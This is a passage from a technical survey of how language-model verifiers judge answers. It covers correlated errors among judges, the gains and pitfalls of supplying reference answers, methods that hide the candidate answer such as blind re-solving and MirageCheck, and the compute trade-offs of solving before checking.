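effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation]

For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or the equivalent of about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly finds that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds does not remove the shared errors.

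Requiring every verifier to accept has the same weakness, because the errors that pass one check are the most likely to pass the next. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates the effect for a solver that is right half of the time and checks that each let through 30% of its errors. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be correct. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure is 95.3%, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong is about 20 times as high.

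Extra checks can't remove errors that the verifiers never catch. If a solver is right 70% of the time and the verifiers always miss the same 10% of its errors, at most about 96% of accepted answers can be correct. Han recommends checks that fail in different ways, such as ones that use a different model family, a tool or an outside source of evidence.

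## Giving the verifier a reference answer from outside

A verifier given a correct reference answer from outside can catch even a mistake that every verifier would make on its own, because it compares two answers instead of solving the problem.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on judging 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect answers to reasoning questions, with and without the reference answer in the prompt. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the answers correctly with the reference and 78.9% without it. Ten of the 12 models scored 8 to 19 percentage points higher with the reference. The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, scored about 44% either way, so comparing an answer with a reference also takes some ability.

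### How to supply a reference

A person, a program or a stronger model can write the reference, at enormously different costs. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote finance questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 60,000 references for about $40.

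The reference can be a bare final answer or a full solution. A bare answer suits questions with one correct value. A full solution also helps the verifier see where the candidate's working went wrong, but the added text may contain mistakes, and a correct candidate that uses a different method will look less like the reference. Krumdick and colleagues chose full solutions. None of the experiments below compares the two forms on the same questions.

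The prompt also has to specify how the verifier should use the reference. It can define a correct answer as one that agrees with the reference, or it can let the verifier decide how much weight to give the reference. The strict definition suits a trustworthy reference. Letting the verifier weigh the reference allows it to overrule one that is wrong, but it may also overrule one that is right.

### Gains when the verifier can't solve the question

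Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, 160 about business and finance and 40 about mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench. Three analysts judged each answer. Five of the models then acted as verifiers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference that a person had written or corrected.

The table shows how well four of the verifiers agreed with the analysts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The scores must allow for chance, because random verdicts would match the analysts' more than 7% of the time.

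| Verifier | Solved: no reference | Solved: own answer | Solved: human reference | Not solved: no reference | Not solved: own answer | Not solved: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

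Human references raised agreement most on questions the verifier couldn't solve, so much of their value comes from supplying missing knowledge. Agreement also rose by 0.12 to 0.20 on questions the verifier had solved. Since the verifier already had the knowledge for those, some of the rise may come from less anchoring or a weaker general tendency to judge answers correct.

Across all the questions, Phi 4 scored 0.72 with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own answers. Yet GPT-4o is the better solver: it answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 52% for Phi 4. Krumdick and colleagues report that even the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more than GPT-4o did when Qwen had the better references.

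The analysts saw the same human references as the verifier when they judged the answers. A mistake in a reference could therefore lead both to the same wrong judgment, which would raise their agreement.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, avoided this problem with a computed answer key. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was, and a program calculated the answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Verifiers judged each answer with the key, with the material the system had retrieved, or with neither. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two error rates and the 20.4% share of correct answers.

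| Verifier | Also shown | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.1% | 2.3% | over 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 45.7% | 41.1% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 67% |

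A verifier can't confirm a median over many devices by reading the answer, so even a strong model rejected nearly a third of the correct answers. The retrieved material hardly helped Opus 5.5, because it contained at most eight passages and an answer could depend on hundreds of papers. The hardest errors to spot came from a system that queried the database directly. Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers with no help, 26.0% after reading the queries and their results, and 0.8% with the answer key.

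The key came with a tolerance rule, for example that a median may be off by up to 5%, and the verifiers apparently had no such rule in the other conditions. False rejections may have fallen partly because the verifiers knew how close an answer had to be. The program that decided which answers were correct also used this key and rule, so the results with the key show that Opus 5.5 can compare two answers accurately, but not whether it can solve the questions.

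### Shared errors and self-contradictions

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested whether a reference removes errors that several verifiers share. Three small models judged short factual claims, half true and half with an altered detail, such as a film release moved from July 12 to July 14. When the altered detail was a number and the models had no reference, the majority accepted 42.7% of the false claims and 58.1% of the true ones. With a trusted reference, the models accepted none of the false claims and all of the true ones.

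Those false claims were small edits of true ones, so the reference contradicted them directly. A harder test used 190 false scientific claims that weren't edits of the reference text. Without a reference, all three verifiers accepted the same 10 claims. When they could read the abstract of the relevant paper, no claim was accepted by all three. Individual verifiers accepted between 10% and 43% of the claims without the abstract, and between 2% and 6% with it. The average correlation between their errors on false claims fell from 0.31 to 0.11. By Kohli's formula, the three verifiers were equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes without the abstract and 2.5 with it.

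The two versions of the prompt also differed in whether they asked the verifier to decide if the claim was factually correct (without a reference) or consistent with the reference (with one). This may explain why the reference made the verifier worse at rejecting claims that contradict themselves, since a verifier that looks only for a conflict with the reference can miss a conflict within the claim. The majority accepted about 1% of these claims without a reference and 14% with one.

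Requiring a claim to pass both checks avoids this. When Zhou and Lin used the reference only on claims that had already passed the check without it, the verifier accepted 0.9% of self-contradictory claims. However, only 55% of the true claims passed both checks, while all of them passed the check against the reference alone.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

A good summary or piece of advice can take many forms, so a reference is only one acceptable answer. Shi and colleagues tested references on such tasks by having 11 open models act as verifiers and choose the better of two outputs in five datasets with human judgments. GPT-4o wrote the outside references.

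| Prompt | Reference | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt | None | 72.3% |
| Earlier prompt | Verifier's own answer | 73.3% |
| Earlier prompt | GPT-4o's answer | 74.0% |
| New prompt | None | 73.7% |
| New prompt, with guidance on using the reference | GPT-4o's answer | 79.1% |

Adding GPT-4o's answer to the earlier prompt made little difference. The new prompt worked much better. It told the verifier to check facts against the reference and to compare how closely each output matched the reference in quality. Adding the reference and this guidance to the new prompt produced a gain of 5.4 points. The 6.8-point gain that Shi and colleagues report compares the new prompt with the earlier one.

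The difference matters more for individual models. Llama-3-8B improved by 17.4 points, of which 12.2 came from the new prompt without any reference. Adding a reference changed the score of Llama-3.1-70B, the strongest of the 11 models without one, by only 0.3 points. In a separate test, human-edited references did help verifiers as capable as GPT-4o.

The successful prompt also discourages content that goes beyond the reference, which could count against a good answer that covers something GPT-4o left out. Because the verifiers always chose between two outputs, the results don't show how often this would make them reject a good answer.

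### When the verifier doesn't believe the reference

A strict prompt doesn't guarantee that the verifier will follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. Each question had an original reference, a swapped reference, and two candidate answers, one written to match each reference. The verifier was supposed to accept a candidate that agreed with the reference in the prompt, even if that reference was wrong.

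In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The reference answer had been swapped for the actor Bing Russell, and the candidate answer matched it. GPT-4o rejected the candidate, reasoning that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan.

In a random swap, the wrong reference is another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. Lee and colleagues tested 13 verifiers on four datasets, and the largest drops came from random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns below show how often the verifier followed the swapped reference.

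| Verifier | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted the answer that matched | Rejected the answer that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

The two middle verifiers often accepted the correct answer even though it contradicted the wrong reference. GPT-4o rejected most answers that matched the wrong reference, but it also rejected most correct answers.

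Plausible swaps caused smaller drops than random swaps (22.0 points versus 48.7 for GPT-4o on SciQ). The drop almost disappeared when the swapped reference was the verifier's own wrong answer to the question. Drops were larger when the swapped reference was a famous person and smaller for facts that change quickly. These results suggest that verifiers are less likely to follow a reference when it contradicts something they are highly confident in.

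Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference worked best for random swaps on SciQ, but the drop was still 34.1 points. Worked examples of swapped references left it at 49.2. Step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2, and a majority vote over several such answers gave 65.4. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in every case the verifier had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. For plausible swaps on SciQ, however, reasoning reduced the drop to 17.8 points.

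GPT-5 followed the swapped references almost perfectly, with no drop above 2.8 points on any dataset. Newer verifiers may therefore have less trouble following a correct reference that contradicts their outdated knowledge. But a verifier that follows its reference this closely will also reject correct answers when the reference is wrong.

### When the verifier trusts an incomplete record

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found the opposite problem with an incomplete record. Their verifiers checked answers that cited internet standards, which newer documents can replace. An answer was wrong if it cited a document that was out of date on the day in question. The verifier received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, but no statement that one replaced the other. In most conditions it also received a line from an official record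 about the cited document.

With a complete record, each of the four verifiers caught at least 47 of the 48 wrong citations. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each verifier caught.

| Verifier | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
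|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every verifier did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and a second random choice of deletions gave the same pattern. In most of the missed cases, the verifier didn't raise any objection or mention a conflict between the record and the documents.

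Some of this deference is sensible, since an official record is good evidence and the verifiers had no reason to think that half of the replacements were missing. But "no replacement recorded" is weaker evidence than "in force", and changing the line to the weaker wording recovered few of the lost catches. The verifiers seem to have anchored on the record, giving the line more weight than it deserved.

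Warnings restored most of the lost catches for three of the verifiers, but false alarms also returned. One test used 48 documents that newer documents had updated but not replaced. The record correctly listed all 48 as in force. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of them when it saw only the documents, none when it also had the record, and 8 when the warning was added. The warning apparently made it disregard the whole record, including the correct entries, instead of weighing the record against the documents.

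### How a reference becomes an anchor

Verifiers ignored wrong references in one study and trusted a misleading record in the other, probably because they were more certain of their own answers in the first. A model that knows who Mowgli's enemy is can dismiss "Bing Russell" as a reference answer, whereas two similar abstracts leave doubt about whether one standard replaced the other. This explanation is tentative because the models and tasks also differed. If it is right, a reference influences a verifier most on questions where the verifier is least able to notice that the reference is wrong.

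Wrong references can be common. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3, because of a dropped minus sign. A verifier that followed this reference would reject every correct answer and accept any answer with the same mistake.

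A verifier that follows its references strictly has error rates that depend on how often those references are wrong:

- false rejection rate = share of correct candidates with a wrong reference
- false acceptance rate = share of wrong candidates with a wrong reference × chance that the two wrong answers match

The second formula is the error coincidence rate with whoever wrote the reference in place of the verifier. If 30% of wrong candidates have a wrong reference, and the two wrong answers match 60% of the time (Kim and colleagues' average), the verifier accepts 18% of wrong candidates. A reference from a model related to the solver could therefore reintroduce the shared mistakes it was supposed to catch.

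### Checking the reference

A developer can estimate how many references are wrong by having someone solve a random sample of the problems again without seeing the reference answers. If none of the n references in the sample is found to be wrong, the true share of wrong references is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence, or 5% for a sample of 60. Outside the sample, a reference is most suspect when several separate solvers agree on a different answer. Since the solvers may share a mistake, a person or a calculation should settle those cases.

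*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, includes an easy test of whether a verifier uses the reference properly. For each case, the verifiers also mark three control answers: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. A verifier that gives the reference solution a low mark isn't using it as the standard. High marks for the other two suggest that it rewards legal-sounding text. A developer can add a few swapped references, as Lee and colleagues did, to see whether the verifier follows the reference or what it learned in training.

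Retrieved references need a separate check for relevance. Zhou and Lin tried a keyword search that found relevant evidence for at most 44% of the false scientific claims. Verifiers using this search accepted only about 2% of false claims, but they also accepted only about 30% of true ones, compared with 50% when they had the right abstract. The false acceptance rate can therefore be low even when the search often finds nothing useful.

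If a program can search the reference record, it may be better to leave the record out of the verifier's prompt. In Shah and colleagues' test, a simple lookup in the damaged record would catch the 24 errors whose entries survived. Together, the lookup and GPT-5.5 working from the documents alone would catch 47 of the 48 errors, compared with the 33 that GPT-5.5 caught when it saw both the documents and the damaged record. However, this approach would keep the false alarms that the verifier raises without the record. A person could review the cases where the lookup and the verifier disagree.

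### Correct answers in a different form

Even with a correct reference, verifiers reject some correct answers because they are written differently from the reference. Yan and colleagues found that errors were most common when an answer contained several values in a different order, left an expression unsimplified, or used different words for the same thing. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of numerical answers correctly, but only 87.1% of those with several values and 78.1% of equations.

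Programs that compare answers by fixed rules have more trouble with differences in form. Math-verify, the one Yan and colleagues tested, was right on 85.6% of numerical answers but only 51.6% of text answers, about the same as guessing. It makes sense to let a program accept clear matches and send everything else to a model. The model's prompt should state how much rounding is acceptable, whether order matters and which alternative forms count as correct.

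Missing detail is harder to handle with a rule. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, the verifier had the official answer but sometimes rejected answers for leaving out detail, even though people considered them correct. The study's figures imply a false rejection rate of 15% and a false acceptance rate of about 3%. Before relying on a verifier, a developer can test it on correct answers that are shorter than the reference, reworded, or in a different format. A test that uses only near-copies of the reference would miss these false rejections.

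## Hiding the candidate answer or part of it

When no outside reference exists, a developer can still control how much of the candidate answer the verifier sees. A "blind" check may hide the final answer, any working, or, when the verifier sees several answers, which one it is checking. The table uses the example of Leo's apples, with 11 as the candidate answer.

| Hidden from the verifier | Still visible | How the candidate can still affect the verdict |
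|---|---|---|
| The working | The question and 11 | The verifier can look for a calculation that ends in 11 |
| The final answer | The question and the steps, without the last result | Finishing the steps gives 11 |
| Both | The question alone | It can't, although the verifier may make the same mistake |
| Which answer is the candidate | The question, 11 and 17, unlabelled and in random order | Either number may sway the verifier, but it can't favour 11 for being the proposed answer |

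### Hiding only the working

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents bid to carry out the next step of a task. The system has three verifier prompts for difficult mathematics problems. Two show the full solution. The third, "Blind Re-Derive", leaves out the derivation but includes the claimed final answer. It tells the verifier to solve the problem from scratch and score the claim 1 if the answers match and 0 if they differ.

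Leaving out the derivation protects the verifier from persuasive reasoning, but the claimed answer can still sway its solution. Other prompts that ask a verifier to solve the problem first with the candidate in view have the same problem. The verifier also gives the score itself. Commit-first verification avoids both problems.

Gemp and colleagues didn't measure what this prompt contributes. Their system solved 74.8% of the test problems, compared with 69.2% for a single attempt, but that gain also reflects the bidding and the agents that rewrite solutions. Showing the verifier only the answer makes more sense when it has to test that answer against the problem's conditions, as in *ODSA*.

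### How an answer leaks

A developer who wants to hide the final answer from the verifier has to hide the working too. If the developer deletes only the last line, the verifier might still read "Leo has 20 apples and buys 12, which makes 32. Half of 32 is 16. He then uses 5." It can then get the answer by subtracting 5 from 16. This working also has its steps in the wrong order, and removing the numbers would not hide that mistake, because the verifier would still read "add the apples he buys, halve the total, subtract the apples he uses".

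Answers can also leak through text that a program adds to the second solver's prompt, such as a heading, a file name or feedback from an earlier round. One way to check is to build the prompt twice, with two different candidate answers to the same question. If the solver is supposed to see only the question, the two prompts should be identical.

Some protocols fail this test by design because they use the candidate answer to decide what to ask. The prompt then has to identify the claim to check without revealing what the candidate answer says about it.

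### Checking a draft one claim at a time

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early protocol of this kind. A model drafts an answer, writes questions that check the facts in the draft, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. The model wrote a question about where Clinton was born, answered Chicago, and left her out of the final list.

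That question reveals that Clinton was in the draft, but not what birthplace the draft gave for her. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" would have revealed both. The method lets the model phrase its questions freely, so the model could ask the second kind.

Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that models tend to repeat false statements already in their context, so they compared versions of their method that hide different amounts of that context. In the "joint" version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt, with the draft in view. In the "two-step" version, it answers them in a second prompt that contains only the questions. The "factored" version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either.

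They tested these on 56 requests for people with a given profession and birthplace, using Llama 65B. In the drafts, 17% of the names were right. This rose to 29% with the joint version, 36% with the two-step version and 32% with the factored version. Most of the gain therefore came from checking at all, and hiding the draft added three to seven points. On 418 factual questions, the factored version was only slightly better than the joint one (F1 of 0.48 against 0.46). These differences have no confidence intervals, and the model is from 2023.

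The two-step version cut the number of wrong names per list by about three quarters, but it also cut the number of correct names by about a third. The draft returns to the context for the final revision, so it can still influence the result.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses a similar procedure to create training data. A stronger model reads the first answer from the model being trained and writes a check question. The model being trained answers that question without seeing its first answer, then answers the original question again, this time seeing the check.

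### Reproducing an analysis without its conclusions

*VADE* uses hiding to check whole analyses of company filings, laws and other professional documents. One AI worker builds a reference analysis from quoted evidence. A second receives the objective, the quotations and a neutral description of each required result, including its unit, but none of the values. Even the names of the results are codes such as "output-001". If the evidence doesn't settle a result, the second worker must report a gap instead of guessing. A third worker then compares the two analyses item by item. It rechecks the evidence even where the analyses agree, because both may rest on the same false premise.

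Keeping hints out of a prompt takes deliberate effort. After this comparison, the system writes the question that future solvers will see, and a final check edits the wording if necessary. In finance, 32% of these checks changed the wording, and 29% of those changes removed a hint about the answer.

The project also tested whether a reader of the analysis would find the same errors as a worker who never sees it. It gave an AI inspector the analyses containing 133 defects that reproduction had exposed, along with their evidence. A second inspector then checked them again with access to the first one's report. Both used the same model and budget as the reproducing worker. Together they identified 57% of the defects, came close on 11% and missed 32%.

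The inspectors did worst when an analysis was internally consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer, missing 16 of 28 such defects. Someone who starts from the evidence may reach that other answer even though following the analysis step by step reveals nothing wrong.

This is good evidence that hidden reproduction catches errors that reading misses. It doesn't show that reproduction catches more errors overall, because the test includes only defects that reproduction had already found. A fairer test would plant errors in advance and count how many each method finds.

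Hiding the values also fails if someone chose the evidence with a particular answer in mind. In one banking task, the second worker reproduced the expected result from the excerpts it received. But the question allowed other sources, and one of them contained a figure for California that supported a different answer, one the scoring would have rejected. The choice of excerpts had led the second worker to the first one's answer even though that answer was hidden.

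### When the verifier repeats the mistake

Showing the verifier only the question hides the candidate answer completely. Jin and colleagues tested how much this helps with questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether a finding is present. They used five datasets and six small open models that accept images, three of them built for medicine. Each model answered the questions, then judged its own answers in a fresh context that included the image.

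On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the other five models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. The models' general preference for their own style explains only part of this. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own answers in both groups, but on average by 7 points more when the answers were wrong (95% interval 2 to 12). Two of the six models showed no such difference.

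When the models solved the questions again without seeing their wrong answers, they repeated the original error 79.0% of the time, counting new answers that were only compatible with the error. In a stricter rescoring of 1,503 cases, 75.7% of the new answers repeated the error, 8.3% were correct, and 16.0% contained a different error or were unclear.

Hiding the candidate removed its pull but left the shared mistake in place.

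Across all five datasets, hidden re-solving accepted 89.6% of wrong candidates when the verdict depended only on whether the candidate matched the new answer. The ordinary check accepted 72.9%. (This figure differs from the 71.0% above because the paper's tables are not fully consistent.) Hiding the candidate made the check worse here because an ordinary verifier sometimes rejects an answer it would have given itself.

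Re-solving helped a little as a second filter. When a candidate answer on the PMC-VQA dataset had to match a new solution as well as pass the ordinary check, false acceptance fell from 72.5% to 64.9%, while false rejection rose from 14.8% to 18.7%.

These conditions are unfavourable for re-solving. The same model wrote and checked each answer, and some of the questions were yes-or-no, so two wrong answers to them always matched. In Zhou's test on school mathematics, where re-solving worked almost perfectly, the verifier could solve 93% of the questions when it worked them out itself. A verifier from another model family would probably repeat fewer errors on medical images too, but the study doesn't test hidden re-solving across models.

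### Turning a disagreement into an observation

Jin and colleagues concluded that the verifier needs to look for specific evidence in the image that the candidate is wrong. Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks only candidates that have passed the ordinary check. Suppose the question is what a chest X-ray shows, and the accepted candidate is "fluid around the left lung".

1. **Rival answer.** The model answers the question again in a fresh context, without seeing the candidate. This time it answers "fluid around the right lung".
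2. **Contrast.** A call that sees both answers but not the image writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "On which side is the fluid?"
3. **Measure.** A fresh call sees the image and this question, but neither answer. It records what it observes, and the program stores the observation.
4. **Bind.** A last call sees the observation and both answers, but not the image. The answers are unlabelled and in random order. The candidate stays accepted only if this call picks it as the answer that the observation supports.

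The rival doesn't count as a vote against the candidate. It only determines what to look for, and the observation can support either answer.

Hiding which answer is the candidate addresses a weakness the study found in one of the models, Phi-4. The researchers took 255 pairs of conflicting answers in which Phi-4 had accepted the candidate, and made the other answer the candidate instead. Phi-4 accepted that one too in 187 cases. When the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

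The table shows averages over the five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct candidates accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The false rejection rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 72.9% | 16% | 55.5% |
| Solve again without the candidate, then compare | 89.6% | 5% | 52.6% |
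| Describe the image first, then judge the candidate | 58.9% | 26% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 38% | 61.2% |

MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers than the other methods. On PMC-VQA, it withdrew 44% of the false acceptances and 19% of the correct ones. Random withdrawals would remove equal shares of both, so the gain there didn't come only from rejecting more answers. On MedXpert-QA, however, its balanced accuracy was slightly below the ordinary check's, so it did little beyond rejecting more answers.

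The size of the improvement is uncertain. In the table above, MirageCheck's false acceptance rate is 19.4 points lower than that of the next best method. The paper's headline figure is 14.6 points, which comes from a table of results by model, where MirageCheck's rate is 44.8%.

MirageCheck loses 38% of correct answers, which is a lot for a check that is still weak. In a related test, the models initially answered about 41% of the questions correctly. At that rate, by the odds formula, an answer that passes the ordinary check would be right about 45% of the time, and one that passes MirageCheck about 52%.

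In that related test, the models revised their answers over five rounds of feedback from the verifier. With the ordinary check, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the decline but did not meaningfully improve the answers.

#### What the hiding contributes

Two variants, run on a sample from the PathVQA dataset, each removed part of the hiding to test its effect. Showing both answers to the call that observes the image raised false acceptance by 3.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.6). Revealing in the last step which answer was the candidate raised it by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Both figures are averages over the whole sample, but only 361 cases reached the changed steps, so the effect on those cases was larger.

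Removing a whole step worsened results more. False acceptance rose from 53.0% to 68.8% without the separate observation, and to 72.4% without the contrasting question. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking a question that distinguishes the two answers and using the observation to choose between them.

Another experiment supports this. Verifiers judged statements about whether a marked region was left or right of the image's centre, or above or below it. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was equally accurate but irrelevant.

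#### What someone copying the method would have to settle

MirageCheck averaged 9.17 model calls per answer on the two datasets with full records, but the ordinary check and the four steps above add up to only five. Retries after unreadable replies may explain part of the difference, though Jin and colleagues don't break the figure down.

Extra calls alone don't produce the same result. On a subset of two datasets, a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong candidates, and repeated re-solving accepted almost all of them. This comparison is weak because the calls ran at temperature zero, so the repeats were probably nearly identical.

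The paper also doesn't explain what happens when the second answer agrees with the candidate. The re-solving test suggests that this is common when the candidate is wrong, and when the answers agree, there is no disagreement to turn into a question. One option is to ask the model for its two most likely answers and use whichever differs from the candidate as the rival.

### Judging from a frozen record

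The last step of MirageCheck relies on a stored observation and can't look at the image again. Such a restriction can make verdicts worse. In Singh's "evidence lock" study, described earlier, verdicts based only on a frozen record of evidence agreed with human preferences less often than verdicts from a single call that included the answers.

The study also tested a version that hid more. Two separate calls each assessed one answer without seeing the other, and a third call chose between the answers using only those assessments, which it could not revise. Agreement was lower still in this version.

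| Version | Calls | Tokens written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement, Claude | Agreement, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with an explanation | 1 | 1,279 | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Criteria and evidence, then verdict | 1 | 1,864 | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Frozen evidence, verdict from it alone | 2 | 4,183 | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Separate frozen assessments, verdict from them alone | 3 | 6,825 | 67.3% | 69.2% |

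For Claude, freezing the evidence took more than twice as many tokens as collecting it in the same call as the verdict. Asking for evidence did no harm by itself (second row).

Singh suspects that the records leave out details that matter for the decision. In line with this, when Claude collected evidence and judged in one call, 72% of its explanations included the consideration that people had found decisive, compared with 65% with the frozen record and 62% with separate assessments. A language model classified the explanations, and the percentages don't show what caused the loss.

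The design can't show why agreement fell, because the frozen version adds a call, removes the original answers, separates collecting evidence from deciding, and prevents changes to the record all at once. An experimenter could isolate the effect of removing the answers by keeping the two calls and the frozen record but also giving the second call the original answers. If agreement recovered, removing the answers caused the drop, and if it didn't, one of the other changes did. Singh recommends keeping the answers available to the final judge, which is sensible, but the study didn't test it.

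Missing details are less of a problem for MirageCheck, because its observation only has to answer one question, which the method writes based on how the answers differ. In Singh's study, the first call had to predict which details would matter. But an observation can also be wrong, and MirageCheck's last step can't detect the error without the image. That may be one reason it rejects so many correct answers. Giving the last call the image would let it detect a bad observation, but it would then receive the image and the candidate together, as an ordinary verifier does.

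## What independent solving costs, and when to check the shown answer instead

If the candidate stays out of view, the verifier has to produce an answer of its own, and that takes computation. Let S be the number of tokens the verifier needs to solve a question, M the number for comparing two answers, and V the number for checking a candidate directly. The verifier can solve a question once and reuse its answer for all N candidates to that question, so:

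cost per candidate = S ÷ N + M

If S is 6,000, M is 100 and V is 2,000 (invented values), solving first takes 6,100 tokens for a single candidate, about three times as many as checking it directly, but only 850 tokens per candidate for eight. Solving first uses fewer tokens when N exceeds S ÷ (V − M), which is 3.2 here, so it takes at least four candidates. Training and rejection sampling often produce many candidates for one question, while a chatbot that gets a new question from every user has only one candidate for each.

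These values favor direct checking, because in practice V is often close to S or above it. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured the compute for 32 solutions to a competition mathematics problem. Checking each solution once with a verifier that reasons in writing took over 50% more compute than writing the solutions. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B checked its own answers and repaired them if necessary. The second pass used about 0.9 times as many tokens as the first attempt on one mathematics benchmark and 1.5 times as many on another. If V is larger than S + M, solving first takes less compute even for one candidate.

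### False rejections and repeated solving

Human review may cost more than tokens. Suppose 700 of 1,000 candidates are correct and a person reviews every rejection. A verifier with an 80% solve rate that requires a match rejects 140 of the correct candidates, while a direct check with a 5% false rejection rate rejects 35. At ten minutes each, the 105 extra reviews take 17.5 hours. With eight candidates per question, solving first saves 1.15 million tokens across the batch, or $11.50 at an assumed price of $10 per million. The direct check may let through more wrong answers, which can cost more than the tokens or the reviews.

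When an automatic retry replaces the reviewer, a wrong stored answer affects every candidate for that question. The verifier keeps rejecting correct answers until the solver makes the same mistake or the budget runs out. It makes sense to solve the question again after two or three rejections in a row.

False rejections do the most harm when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied software agents that had one try at each issue. Filtering their fixes through a verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes.

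Solving the question three times and storing the most common answer protects against occasional mistakes, but not against a mistake the verifier makes every time. It takes 3S ÷ N + M tokens per candidate, or 2,350 in the example with eight candidates. Solving first then uses fewer tokens than direct checking only when there are at least ten candidates.

### More solutions or more checks?

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, extends independent solving by having a model solve the question many times, each time without seeing its other solutions, and selecting the most common final answer. It uses agreement between the solutions in place of a verifier, so it has the same weakness as commit-first verification. If most of the solutions share a mistake, voting selects the wrong answer.

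Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared voting with direct checking on a fixed budget. In the checking method, a verifier reads each solution several times, and the solution with the highest average score wins. If λ is the length of a check relative to a solution (V ÷ S), then:

total cost = number of solutions × (1 + λ × checks per solution)

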